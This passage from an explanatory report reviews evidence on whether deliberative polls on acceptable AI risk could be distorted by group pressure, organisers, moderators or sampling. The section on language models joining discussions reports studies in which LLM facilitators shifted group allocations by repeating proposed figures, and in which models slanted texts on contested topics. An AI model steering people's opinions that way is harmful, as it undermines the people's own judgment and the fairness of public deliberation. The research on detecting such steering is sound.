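Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Eleven of the polls took place in the United States, five in Britain and the rest in Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. The researchers analysed 2,601 "group-issue pairs", each of which is one group's opinions on one issue. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three quantities for each pair:

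homogenization = spread before − spread after

polarization = (average after − average before) × S

domination = (average after − average before) × R

Spread means the standard deviation. S is 1 if the group's average started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below, so polarization is positive when a group moves towards the extreme it started nearer to. R is 1 if the group's socially advantaged members started with a higher average than the whole group and −1 if lower, so domination is positive when the group moves towards the advantaged members' original view. Luskin and colleagues calculated domination separately for men, people with above-median education, people with above-median income, and people with all three advantages.

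Here is how the formulas work for an imaginary group of six who rate a proposal to license AI developers.

| Participant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ines | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Julia | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Karl | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Leo | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Marco | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.238 | 0.163 |

Homogenization is 0.238 − 0.163, or 0.075. The average started above 0.5 and rose by 0.1, so polarization is +0.1. The three men started with an average of 0.4, below the group's 0.6, and the group moved away from them, so domination by men is −0.1. This group became more extreme and more alike, as Sunstein would predict, but the men did not dominate it. We can't tell from the formulas whether Marco gave in to pressure or heard a good argument.

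The real groups changed much less on average.

| Measure | Average size | Share of pairs in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | +0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | +0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

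Groups moved towards the middle slightly more often than towards the extreme. Average polarization was −0.022, a slightly smaller shift than if five members of a group of twenty had each moved 0.1 towards the middle. Participants did change their opinions. A group's average typically moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other, so if every group had moved towards its nearer extreme, average polarization would have been +0.092.

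Random error may explain some of the apparent moderation. Suppose a group's true average is 0.5, but careless answers put it at 0.53 or 0.47 in the first survey. The second survey's average will probably be closer to 0.5, and the formula will count this as moderation even though nobody changed their mind. This affects only groups that start near the middle, but it could hide a little real polarization. The slight homogenization could also have a cause other than group pressure, since the control groups in Meta's forums gave more similar answers the second time without deliberating. Luskin and colleagues don't subtract a control group's change from these measures.

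Their definition of moderation is also broader than the word's ordinary meaning. A group that moves from 0.55 to 0.3 counts as moderating because it moved away from the extreme it started closer to, even though it ends up four times as far from neutral (0.5) as it began.

Fishkin, one of the four authors, created the method they are evaluating, and Luskin has worked on it with him since the early polls. They have published their data, so others can check the calculations. But the same people helped design many of the polls and chose how to define distortion.

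### How distorted groups can disappear in an average

Even if we accept the averages, the result in a particular group may still be distorted. About 1,180 of the 2,601 pairs polarized. Suppose a forceful speaker in each group shifts opinion by 0.1, towards the nearer extreme in half of the groups and towards the middle in the other half. Average polarization would be zero, even though one person had distorted the result in every group.

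Distortions might not cancel out in a poll on AI risk, because all the groups would discuss the same question and most would probably start with the same lean. Group pressure could then push nearly all of them the same way. We can't tell from an average over 139 issues, from the British monarchy to electricity supply in Texas, whether that happens on any one issue. The data also contain a hint of the pattern Sunstein describes. Groups whose members became more alike tended to polarize, though the correlation was modest (0.36).

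### When convergence is a correction

Convergence and polarization distort the result only if they move people away from their full-consideration attitudes. In the example, discussion moved the six people's average from 0.6 to 0.7. This improved their opinions if they would average 0.75 with unlimited information and reflection, but worsened them if they would average 0.5. The polarization score is +0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the discussion helped.

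Luskin and colleagues theorize that good discussion corrects two distortions in people's opinions. Like-minded friends and selective news coverage push opinions apart, so discussion should bring them back together. Inattention has the opposite effect, because people who have never thought about an issue tend to stay near the middle, so discussion should spread them out and make some of them more extreme. If the two forces are about equally strong, fair-minded deliberation should produce homogenization and polarization about half the time. If the forces pushing people apart are slightly stronger, it should produce a little more convergence and moderation, as it did in the 21 polls.

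The theory fits the results, but so does a mixture of good arguments and social pressures that happen to cancel out. The assumption that the two forces roughly balance is a guess, as Luskin and colleagues more or less acknowledge.

Convergence in estimates of AI risk would be less suspicious than convergence in acceptable risk levels. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe because they have read different things should move closer together once they read the same briefing. There is less reason to expect their acceptable risk levels to converge, as Ana and Carla's disagreement about motorcycling showed. If a panel's acceptable risk levels converged while its risk estimates stayed as far apart, organisers would have some reason to suspect group pressure.

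### Does it matter who else is at the table?

Evidence from outside Fishkin's circle comes from a day of discussions about the US federal budget that AmericaSpeaks held in 19 cities in June 2010. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, analysed surveys from 2,793 participants at 339 tables. The organisers recruited people through local groups instead of drawing a random sample, so this was not a deliberative poll. But they assigned people to tables at random, so some participants sat among conservatives and others among liberals by chance.

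Who else sat at the table made a large difference. People moved right at more conservative tables and left at more liberal ones, whatever their own politics. Esterling and colleagues reasoned that if groups polarize, a more conservative table should move conservatives disproportionately far right, and a more liberal table should move liberals disproportionately far left. They found no sign of this extra movement, either here or at a similar event on health care in California in 2007.

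This result is only partly reassuring, because a conservative at a conservative table still ended up further right than she would have at a mixed one. That is compatible with what happened in Colorado Springs. The study is evidence against a runaway effect among people who agree, but it also shows that random assignment to tables influenced people's final opinions. Most of that chance variation averages out across 339 tables, but more of it would remain with twenty groups. The poll's result also becomes less precise when members of a group move together.

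Esterling and colleagues doubt that participants were conforming, because they completed the final survey privately. The Colorado groups' anonymous answers weaken that argument. Stronger evidence against conformity is that participants who found the discussion informative tended to move away from their own side's views. Liberals among them became more open to cutting government programmes, and conservatives to taxing the rich. But people who have changed their minds may call a discussion informative because they want to think they had a good reason.

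### Eighty studies with mixed results

*Deliberation and polarization* covers 80 studies from 1966 to 2022, ranging from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Sixty-seven found that discussion affected polarization, including 29 that found an increase and 31 that found a decrease. The remaining 20 studies were inconclusive or had results that depended on some other factor. Results also differed greatly between types of study, which these totals don't show.

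| Type of study | Found more polarization | Found less polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups (11 studies) | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups (42) | 26% | 55% |
| With a moderator (46) | 24% | 52% |
| Without a moderator (25) | 56% | 16% |
| Political science (39) | 35% | 59% |
| Social psychology (19) | 58% | 16% |

Deliberative polls have mixed groups and moderators, so they resemble the studies that mostly found less polarization. But these features tend to occur together. Political scientists usually study moderated discussions among varied participants, while psychologists often give small groups a brief task, so simply counting studies can't show which feature matters. Caluwaerts and colleagues also suspect that researchers more readily publish what their field expects. Political scientists hope that deliberation will calm disagreements, while psychologists expect groups to go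 to extremes.

The count mixes different outcomes too. Some studies measured movement towards one extreme, others measured whether a group split into two camps, and about a third measured hostility between opposing sides. Discussion reduced hostility in 54% of the studies that measured it. It reduced polarization of opinions in only 34% of the studies that measured that, and increased it in 42%. The figures on opinions are the relevant ones for setting a risk limit.

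The review is also not fully independent of Fishkin's work, because the list of studies in its supplemental material includes America in One Room and Uganda's first deliberative polls.

### Who does the talking

Small groups can also distort opinion if confident or high-status people do most of the talking. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) summarises jury studies in which men and jurors with more education or higher incomes spoke more than the others, and in which people who spoke more had more influence. The foreperson was almost always a man.

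Siu, then deputy director of Fishkin's centre at Stanford, looked for the same pattern in five American deliberative polls with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. She counted each person's words, statements and minutes of speaking. Men and women didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. People with higher incomes spoke for longer but less often. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes and white participants for 13.

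She then checked whether groups moved towards the original views of their more privileged members. On average, 51.5% of groups moved towards the men's view, 52.6% towards that of people with higher incomes, 54.2% towards that of the better educated and 48.4% towards that of white participants. Chance alone would give 50%. In one of the five polls, though, 71% of groups moved towards the view of the better educated. She also found that people who spoke more didn't have significantly more influence on the others' opinions.

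Siu's polls appear to be among the 21 that Luskin and colleagues analysed, so her findings on influence don't count as separate confirmation. Four of her five polls took place online, with software that put speakers in a queue and let the moderator mute them. Groups without such controls may be less equal.

The rules of a discussion seem to matter. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, describe an experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues in which women were at much less of a disadvantage when the group decided by majority and had a large majority of women, or when it had to be unanimous and had few women. A deliberative poll has no group decision, so neither result applies directly. Myers and Mendelberg also warn that equal speaking time may not be enough, because listeners can give less weight to the same point when a lower-status person makes it.

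### Opinions about policy and opinions about risk

Almost all the reassuring evidence is about politics in general. The questions in the 21 polls cover subjects such as crime, pensions, foreign policy and public works. A few involve trading one harm for another. British participants said whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or let a guilty one go free, and Americans weighed finding every potential terrorist against falsely accusing innocent people. None of the questions is about what level of risk is acceptable. The AmericaSpeaks event was about taxes and spending, and global warming was the closest the Colorado groups came to discussing a hazard.

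The early experiments asked for a probability, but about someone who would take the risk himself and stood to gain from it. Stoner's groups also had to agree on an answer, and they had no briefing or experts. Luskin and colleagues note that deciding as a group may itself make people more willing to take risks, and deliberative polls avoid group decisions.

The Michigan trial on dementia research is closer to a deliberative poll and also asked about risk. Nearly everyone was willing to join the drug study beforehand, so group polarization could explain why deliberation made people more willing. Polarization can't easily explain the similar rise for the gene-transfer study, because participants started out almost evenly split and there was hardly any lean to exaggerate.

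A poll that asked people for the highest AI risk they would accept would need different measures of distortion. A probability has no neutral midpoint like the 0.5 on an opinion scale, so researchers would have to decide beforehand which limits count as cautious and which as permissive. They would also have to choose how to measure the spread of answers. Suppose three people would accept risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the first lowers her limit to 1 in 200, the standard deviation falls by about half, which looks like strong homogenization, but the highest limit is still 5,000 times the lowest. Measuring the spread in powers of ten would avoid this mistake, because a change from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 would count the same as a change from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million.

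## Can organisers and moderators steer the outcome?

Social pressure varies from one small group to the next, so some of its effects may cancel out across a whole poll. The organisers' choices can't cancel out, because every participant gets the same questions, options, briefing and experts. Twenty human moderators will probably have different views, so their influence may partly cancel out, but a single piece of software moderating every group can push them all in the same direction.

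### What organisers decide

Organisers first choose how to word the question. A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year adds up to about 1% over a century. Some people might accept the first figure and reject the second, although both describe the same risk.

Organisers also write the options. Suppose a poll asks which safeguards an AI product needs but doesn't offer the option of keeping it off the market. Participants who would rather the product not be released can only pick the strictest safeguard, and the results will count them as supporters of a carefully managed release.

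A list of numbers can steer people too. One poll might offer limits of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and another might offer 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. People who avoid extreme options, as one critic feared Korean participants would, will choose the middle limit, which is 1,000 times stricter in the second poll. People don't always choose the middle option, and few Japanese participants did so on nuclear power. But people who have never thought about small probabilities may rely more heavily on the list.

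The briefing affects which comparisons people have in mind. A 1 in 1,000 risk looks reckless next to commercial aviation, but much less so next to motorcycling. Choosing experts is also difficult, because a "balanced" panel could mean one expert who expects a catastrophe and one who dismisses the idea, or a panel that matches the spread of opinion in the field. The two panels would leave participants with different impressions of how worried experts are.

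Some of the organiser's choices are small. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the software that Stanford uses for online deliberative polls. The organiser typically sets the order of the topics and arguments, and selects which arguments appear on the main screen and which appear only if participants click "View details".

Organisers also decide how people can answer the final survey. If they remove the "don't know" option, as the Korean organisers did for the last question on the reactors, everyone who is still unsure has to choose a side.

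### Does discussion correct a slanted briefing?

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether conversation protects people from one-sided framing. Participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform as a question of either free speech or special interests, and the choice of article affected their opinions. The effect persisted when people discussed the issue only with others who had read the same version, but disappeared when groups included readers of both. The framing effects were short-lived in any case.

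Everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing, so discussion will correct a slanted one only if the participants or the experts bring in another way of looking at the issue. Participants probably would on a familiar subject such as taxes, but few people arrive with their own view of how to judge a small chance of an enormous harm. Framing effects fade, but this doesn't help much because organisers measure post-deliberation opinion at the end of the event.

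### When moderators take sides

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) let 107 Yale students choose the requirements for their politics course. The students met in 24 groups of four to six. They discussed the written work for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams. The majority's choice bound the whole class. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

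Moderators stayed neutral in some randomly chosen discussions. In others, they read out three short scripted statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke.

In groups with a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for a long essay over a series of short ones. When the moderator argued for the long essay, about 38% voted for it, roughly triple the share who had wanted it beforehand (4 of 32 students). Moderators who argued for the short essays reduced support for the long one by 14 points, though that result was only weakly significant. In the discussion of exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the popular one by about 20 points.

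The moderators who took sides influenced their groups, even though they complained that the script prevented them from doing so. This suggests that moderators can sway a group without noticing.

The moderators' statements contained arguments as well as a preference. In one script, for instance, the moderator warned that coming up with three separate ideas is the hardest part of writing three essays. Students may have found this a good point, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of hearing it from the moderator. The students also had no briefing or experts to give them the other side.

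Organisers of deliberative polls tell moderators not to express opinions, so the 20-point effect is not an estimate of the bias in a typical poll. Spada and Vreeland are more worried about consultations used to decide how to spend public money. At meetings on the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada saw moderators shout and warn critics of the city government that their projects would get no funding.

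They also suggest that professional moderators in deliberative polls may favour agreement without meaning to, because they often have training in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy the event. This could be one reason groups in deliberative polls don't polarise on average, while unmoderated groups in laboratories often do.

Spada and Vreeland describe several related studies. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in results, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own preferences. However, the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the event, so the groups could have influenced the moderators. Farrar and colleagues found no robust difference between active and passive moderators, but neither kind expressed an opinion. Park's laboratory experiment built on the Yale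 method and is the closest of these studies to a replication. In it, moderators with more expertise had more influence.

Moderators affect a poll's overall result more when they lean the same way. Suppose each of 20 moderators shifts opinion in their group by 20 points towards their own view. If fifteen favour stricter limits on AI and five favour looser ones, the overall result moves 10 points towards stricter limits. An organiser who recruited all the moderators from AI companies, or from groups that campaign against them, could easily end up with a team that leans one way.

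### Neutral rules can change opinions too

In some of the Yale groups, again chosen at random, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. This rule raised support for the long essay by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator who argued for it. It did not significantly change the vote on exams. Spada and Vreeland suggest that the rule may protect people with minority views, though an effect on one vote out of two is weak support for that.

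In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) varied only the instructions moderators gave about taking positions. In March 2012, 122 students in Geneva discussed whether long-term foreign residents should have the right to vote and stand for office. Moderators asked some groups to begin by stating and justifying a position, others to begin by only introducing themselves, and a third set to discuss values and facts before taking positions.

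Opinions changed most in the groups that began with introductions. But those participants showed no gain in knowledge, their discussions were poor, and the other members' initial views influenced them the most. Participants who had to take a position at the start changed their opinions least, learned more and had better discussions.

Deliberative polls also begin with brief introductions, according to the moderator guidelines that Gelauff and colleagues summarise. Unlike the Geneva students, poll participants get a briefing and access to experts, so their discussions may be much better. Still, the Geneva results are a reason not to treat a large opinion shift as a sign of good deliberation.

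### Software that follows fixed rules

More than 30,000 people used Stanford's software between 2018 and 2025, including the participants in Meta's forums. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue visible to the whole group, and then gets 45 seconds. Other participants can interrupt for up to 15 seconds, for example to report a sound problem.

If someone hasn't spoken for about three minutes, the software usually sends them a private prompt. Some prompts include the argument from the briefing that the group has discussed least. Participants can vote to move on to the next topic, which takes a majority of the votes cast and at least two people in favour. Even without a vote, the software ends most discussions once they run 20% over their allotted time.

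The software uses AI to transcribe the discussion, track which arguments have come up and flag language that may be abusive. Human supervisors decide what to do about abuse. The software doesn't summarise the discussion, correct false statements or take a position.

These rules treat both sides alike, but they depend on the organisers' list of arguments. If a group has ignored an argument because it is weak, a prompt may bring it up again. And if the organisers left out the case for not releasing a product, the software will never prompt anyone to consider it.

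Gelauff and colleagues developed the software, and their paper mostly describes how it works. They cite two randomised trials of its effect on opinion. The Finnish trial, on drug policy and motoring taxes, compared the software with human moderators online and in person, and found similar shifts in opinion in all three formats. An audio-only trial on agricultural policy in Nepal mostly confirmed this.

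The trials make it unlikely that the software has a large bias of its own, but they can't reveal a bias that all the formats share, such as a slanted briefing. The software skips some prompts at random, so researchers could easily study the effects of individual features, including whether the prompts get people to speak and whether they also change opinions.

### Language models that join the discussion

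Organisers can check the software's prompts in advance because people wrote them or approved the arguments in them. A language model that summarises a discussion or generates its own questions produces new text each time, so nobody can check that text beforehand.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM moderators change what groups decide. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation budget among three charities, and their answers helped determine where $7,200 of real money went. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, each group had one discussion without a moderator, one with a model that summarised, and one with a model that looked for problems such as premature agreement.

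The models didn't significantly increase agreement, but they changed some of the allocations. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting model than with no moderator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising model. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. With nine charities and two models, chance would produce about one difference that passes the usual 5% threshold, but the results for this charity passed a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001).

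The transcripts suggest how it happened. The models often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. Repeating a split made it seem more legitimate and gave the group a number to start from. This would be a serious problem in a discussion of acceptable risk. If one person suggests a limit of 1 in 100 and the model puts it in a summary, the others may adjust from that figure instead of thinking of their own.

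Participants preferred having a model in the discussion, often because they thought it made the conversation more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more equal than without one. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the models shifted the results. Organisers therefore can't rely on satisfaction surveys to detect steering.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In some of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early favourites, without knowing the right answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups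 with GPT-5, compared with 32.6% of those without it.

Some of this improvement may have come from greater agreement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. But the model probably did help groups reason, because when it addressed the whole group, members shared more of their private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 facts instead of 1.7.

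In a poll on AI, this kind of help would be most useful when participants are trying to understand the evidence about a risk. But when they set an acceptable risk level, a model that encouraged agreement could hide differences in values. Both experiments also rewarded groups for agreeing, which deliberative polls don't do.

Models that summarise opinions can give minority views too little or too much weight. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that they tend to smooth over disagreements and lose uncommon views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts a group statement from people's written opinions and revises it after they criticise it. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views fairly, but the revised ones gave minorities too much weight. The process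 also left groups less divided, so it changed some people's opinions.

Bias can enter before the discussion starts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models from several developers systematically slant texts on contested topics when drafting or improving them. Gelauff and colleagues see potential in having AI draft the agenda for human experts to check. The experts might catch a false statement but miss a consistent slant in tone or emphasis.

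### People who distrust AI may stay away

AI moderation can also change who takes part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described tasks such as fact-checking and summarising to 1,850 Germans, randomly attributing each task to a person or an AI system. People were less interested in joining AI-assisted discussions and expected them to be of lower quality. The effect was stronger among those who saw AI as risky.

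This is a particular problem for a poll about AI risk, because the people most likely to stay away are those who would probably want the strictest limits. Suppose half of the population is worried about AI. If 20% of the worried people accept an invitation and 25% of the others do, only 44% of the participants will be worried. The experiment measured interest in taking part, not attendance, so the real difference in attendance could be smaller or larger. Organisers could check by asking everyone about AI in the baseline survey, before mentioning how the discussions will work, and then comparing the answers of those who attend with the answers of those who don't.

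### When AI companies sponsor the poll

A sponsor can influence the results by choosing the subject, even without slanting a briefing or a question. Meta's 2023 forum, for example, was about how chatbots should behave, not about acceptable risk. Meta had an obvious reason to ask about the design of its own product, so this doesn't show that it was avoiding harder questions. But a company that might have to obey a risk limit has little reason to pay for a poll that could recommend a strict one. A group that campaigns for a pause in AI development would have the opposite incentive.

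Companies can also influence a poll through the technology it uses. Weinberg writes that a small number of private firms, mainly large AI developers and makers of civic software, control the systems that AI-assisted deliberation relies on. He compares this to privatising the infrastructure for elections. Public bodies often lack the staff to evaluate these systems and routinely give up their right to audit them. There is also no established international standard for AI tools in democratic deliberation.

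The conflict of interest would be especially clear if a model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic moderated a poll on AI risk, because the company would have its own system in every group discussing its products. Parisi and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested models from all three companies. In their experiments, GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the three participants combined.

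### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The trials in Finland and Nepal tested fixed-rule software, and Druckman and Nelson tested whether mixing people who had seen different frames removes the effect of framing. Several other common safeguards are supported more by reasoning and practice than by such tests.

An outside advisory committee can check a briefing for errors and missing arguments. This works only if its members disagree with one another and the sponsor can't choose them all. A committee that has to approve every option might drop the most controversial ones, such as banning a product, to reach a compromise.

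Letting each side write its own chapter of the briefing, as in South Korea, prevents a single author from framing the whole issue, but it can leave false claims uncorrected. Randomising the order of the chapters keeps either side from always having the advantage of going first, and lets researchers measure that advantage by comparing the two groups of readers. Stanford's software can randomise the order of arguments within the lists for and against a proposal, but organisers don't have to use the feature.

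Publishing transcripts would let outsiders look for moderators who favour one side. It wouldn't undo a moderator's influence, and some participants may speak less freely if they know strangers will read what they say. Stanford's software already produces a transcript for each group, so organisers mainly have to decide how much to release and how to protect people's identities.

Spada and Vreeland recommend asking moderators about their own views beforehand, assigning them to groups at random, or pairing moderators who disagree. They also suggest warning participants that a moderator may influence them, because research has found that warnings help people resist persuasion. Their experiment didn't test any of these measures. Weinberg proposes independently testing whether language models' summaries preserve minority views as well as human summaries do, and barring models that fail the test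 from use in public deliberations.

Organisers could also test for steering within the poll by giving half of the small groups a list of fairly loose risk limits and the other half a much stricter list, with everything else the same. If the first half settled on 1 in 1,000 and the second on 1 in a million, the regulator would know that the list had largely determined the answer. If both halves chose similar limits, the regulator would have good reason to think the list had made little difference.

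## Does the result last, and would another panel reach it?

Even if nobody steers a deliberative poll, it records the opinions of one sample of people on one weekend. Before using it to set a risk limit, a regulator would need to know whether a second panel would choose roughly the same limit, and whether the first panel would still choose it a year later.

### Who turns up

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots shows how a sample shrinks before anyone deliberates. Chang and colleagues give these totals for the four countries.

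| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the baseline survey | 16,344 | – |
| Said they were interested in taking part | 5,476 | 33.5% |
| Received an invitation | 3,974 | 72.6% |
| Took part | 1,545 | 38.9% |

About 9.4% of the 16,344 people who answered the baseline survey deliberated. This slightly understates people's willingness, because the organisers put 1,502 interested people in the control group instead of inviting them. If everyone interested had been invited and had turned up at the same rate, about 13% would have taken part. But the baseline respondents were already self-selected, since YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys.

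The control group had much less to do than the participants, and 73.8% of its members completed the second survey. So although YouGov divided the interested people at random, the people who finished in one group may differ from those who finished in the other. The participants were willing to give up a weekend, and many members of the control group might not have been.

### What weighting can repair

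Weighting corrects a sample by counting some people's answers more than others'. For example, 68% of the American participants had at least some higher education. If the true share among adults were 60%, a statistician would count each of these participants as 0.88 people (60/68) and each of the others as 1.25 people (40/32).

YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and in the United States by race as well. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results are "generalizable to the general population". That conclusion holds only if the people who attended think like people of the same age, gender and education who stayed away.

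Suppose half the people of every age, gender and education level are cautious about risk, and cautious people are half as likely to attend. They will then make up only a third of the participants in every demographic category. If 80% of cautious people and 40% of everyone else would reject a 1 in 1,000 chance of some disaster, 60% of the population would reject it but only 53% of the participants. Weighting the participants by demographics would not correct the 53%, and inviting ten times as many people would only make that estimate more precise.

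Trust in AI companies could cause the same problem. Organisers can reduce it by measuring these attitudes and weighting by them too. Meta's baseline survey included 10,868 people who were not interested in the forum, so researchers could compare their views with the participants'. Chang and colleagues instead compare the participants with the control group. Everyone in that group had also expressed interest, so the comparison can't show how interested people differ from uninterested people.

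Another approach is to select people by attitude from the start. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, which are small mini-publics that question expert witnesses over several days. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to match the population's age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match its views on fully automated decisions, and 64% of the jurors were uncomfortable with them, the same share as in a national survey. But discomfort with automation isn't the same as a risk attitude, and 89% of the jurors had answered an advert on a job website.

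Weighting also happens after the discussions are over. If few elderly people attend, a statistician can double the weight of their final answers, but the younger participants will still have heard little from them.

Heavy weighting also makes a result less precise. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* describes a July 2026 survey of 500 adults in Colorado. The response rate was 8.8%, and weighting could make one person's answers count 6.5 times. The margin of error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for a simple random sample of the same size. If weighting explains the whole difference, the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 242 people.

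### Why 500 participants count as fewer

The usual margin of error assumes that people's answers are independent of one another, which isn't true when people have spent a weekend in the same small group. They have heard the same stories and the same forceful speaker, so their final opinions may be more alike than those of people from different groups.

Statisticians describe this resemblance with a within-group correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. For n participants in groups of m people,

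design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = n ÷ design effect.

The effective sample is the number of independent people whose answers would give an equally precise result. The table applies the formulas to 500 participants in groups of ten, on a question that divides them about evenly. The correlations are hypothetical.

| Within-group correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error |
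|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 345 | 5.3 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 179 | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 13.9 points |

Organisers can calculate the actual correlation within groups from the final survey, because they know who was in which group. Grouping reduces the effective sample size further, on top of the reduction from weighting. With weights as uneven as those in Colorado and a correlation of 0.05, 500 participants would provide about as much information as 167 independent people.

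Smaller groups would increase the effective sample. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred groups of five would have an effective sample of 278 instead of 179, although each participant would hear fewer points of view. Organisers can also change who is in each group between sessions. The Dallas groups stayed together all weekend so that participants could get to know one another, whereas Meta's forums randomly assigned people to new groups for each session, as *Beyond Polarization* explains. Mixing reduces the influence of any one group, but people who never met can then influence each other through someone who met both, so the simple formula no longer applies.

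### One event is close to one observation

All fifty groups in such a poll get the same briefing and hear the same experts, so one unusually persuasive expert may move every group in the same direction. The within-group correlation doesn't reflect this, because it only measures how much the groups differ from one another.

Suppose the choice of briefing and experts makes results vary from one event to the next with a standard deviation of 4 points (also an invented figure). The margins below include both this variation and the sampling error, using a within-group correlation of 0.05.

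| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| One event with 500 people | 9.5 points |
| One event with 5,000 people | 8.0 points |
| Five events with 100 people each, and separate briefings and experts | 6.3 points |

Increasing the number of participants at one event from 500 to 5,000 reduces the margin of error by only 1.5 points, because all of them are affected by whatever was peculiar about the briefing. Even with a million participants, the margin would be about 7.8 points. Splitting the original 500 among five independently organised events reduces the margin more than the tenfold increase does.

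### Panels that considered the same question

Researchers have to repeat events to find out how much results vary between them. Morrell, Johnson and Black (2022), in *Mini-Public Replication*, complain that scholars of deliberation have used replication too little. But a few groups of researchers have put the same question to more than one mini-public.

The two British juries on AI met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and spent five days with the same materials, presentations and facilitators. They considered three decision-making systems: one that was less accurate than a human expert but provided a full explanation, one that was as accurate as the expert and provided a partial explanation, and one that was more accurate than the expert but provided almost no explanation. The jurors voted anonymously on which system to use in four situations.

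van der Veer and colleagues report similar votes from the two juries in three of the four. Across both juries, 86% chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 92% chose it for allocating kidneys. Opinion on criminal justice was much more divided, but in much the same way in both cities.

On recruitment, however, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three. A regulator who saw only the Coventry vote would have concluded that the public had a clear preference. If the jurors had voted independently, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. The juries voted on four situations, so one such gap isn't very surprising. Jurors who had just spent a week together probably didn't vote independently, which makes chance an even more plausible explanation.

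Three Scottish juries on wind farms disagreed much more. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes how 47 people in three towns considered what principles should guide decisions on wind farms. Each jury met on two days, a few weeks apart, between October 2013 and February 2014. The table shows average support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12.

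| Jury | Start | After the witnesses | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (no wind farm nearby) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (wind farm proposed) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (large wind farm operating) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.28 |

The Helensburgh and Aberfeldy panels had the same witnesses, but on the first day support fell by 7 points in Helensburgh and by only 1 in Aberfeldy. The gap between them grew from about 4 points at the start to more than 10 at the end. Panels given the same briefing can therefore change their views by different amounts.

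The researchers chose the towns because their circumstances differed, so the juries were not exact replications. The proposed wind farm may have worried people in Helensburgh, and several jurors there preferred nuclear power, possibly because a nuclear submarine base nearby employs many local people. Attendance also mattered, because a few absences can change the discussion in a jury of 14. The recruitment company found that most of the people who didn't turn up in Helensburgh were moderate supporters of wind energy. The one remaining juror in favour of wind farms reported feeling like "the only one".

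A national deliberative poll has many more participants, from many places, so its results are unlikely to vary this much. Some findings on AI have also appeared in more than one country. Meta reports that participants in both India and the United States at the 2025 forum on AI agents preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones.

In each of these cases, one team prepared the materials for all the panels. Agreement between the panels suggests that different people would reach the same view with those materials. It doesn't show what they would have concluded from a briefing written by somebody else. The five separate events in the table above would average out such differences between briefings.

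### Dallas, ten months later

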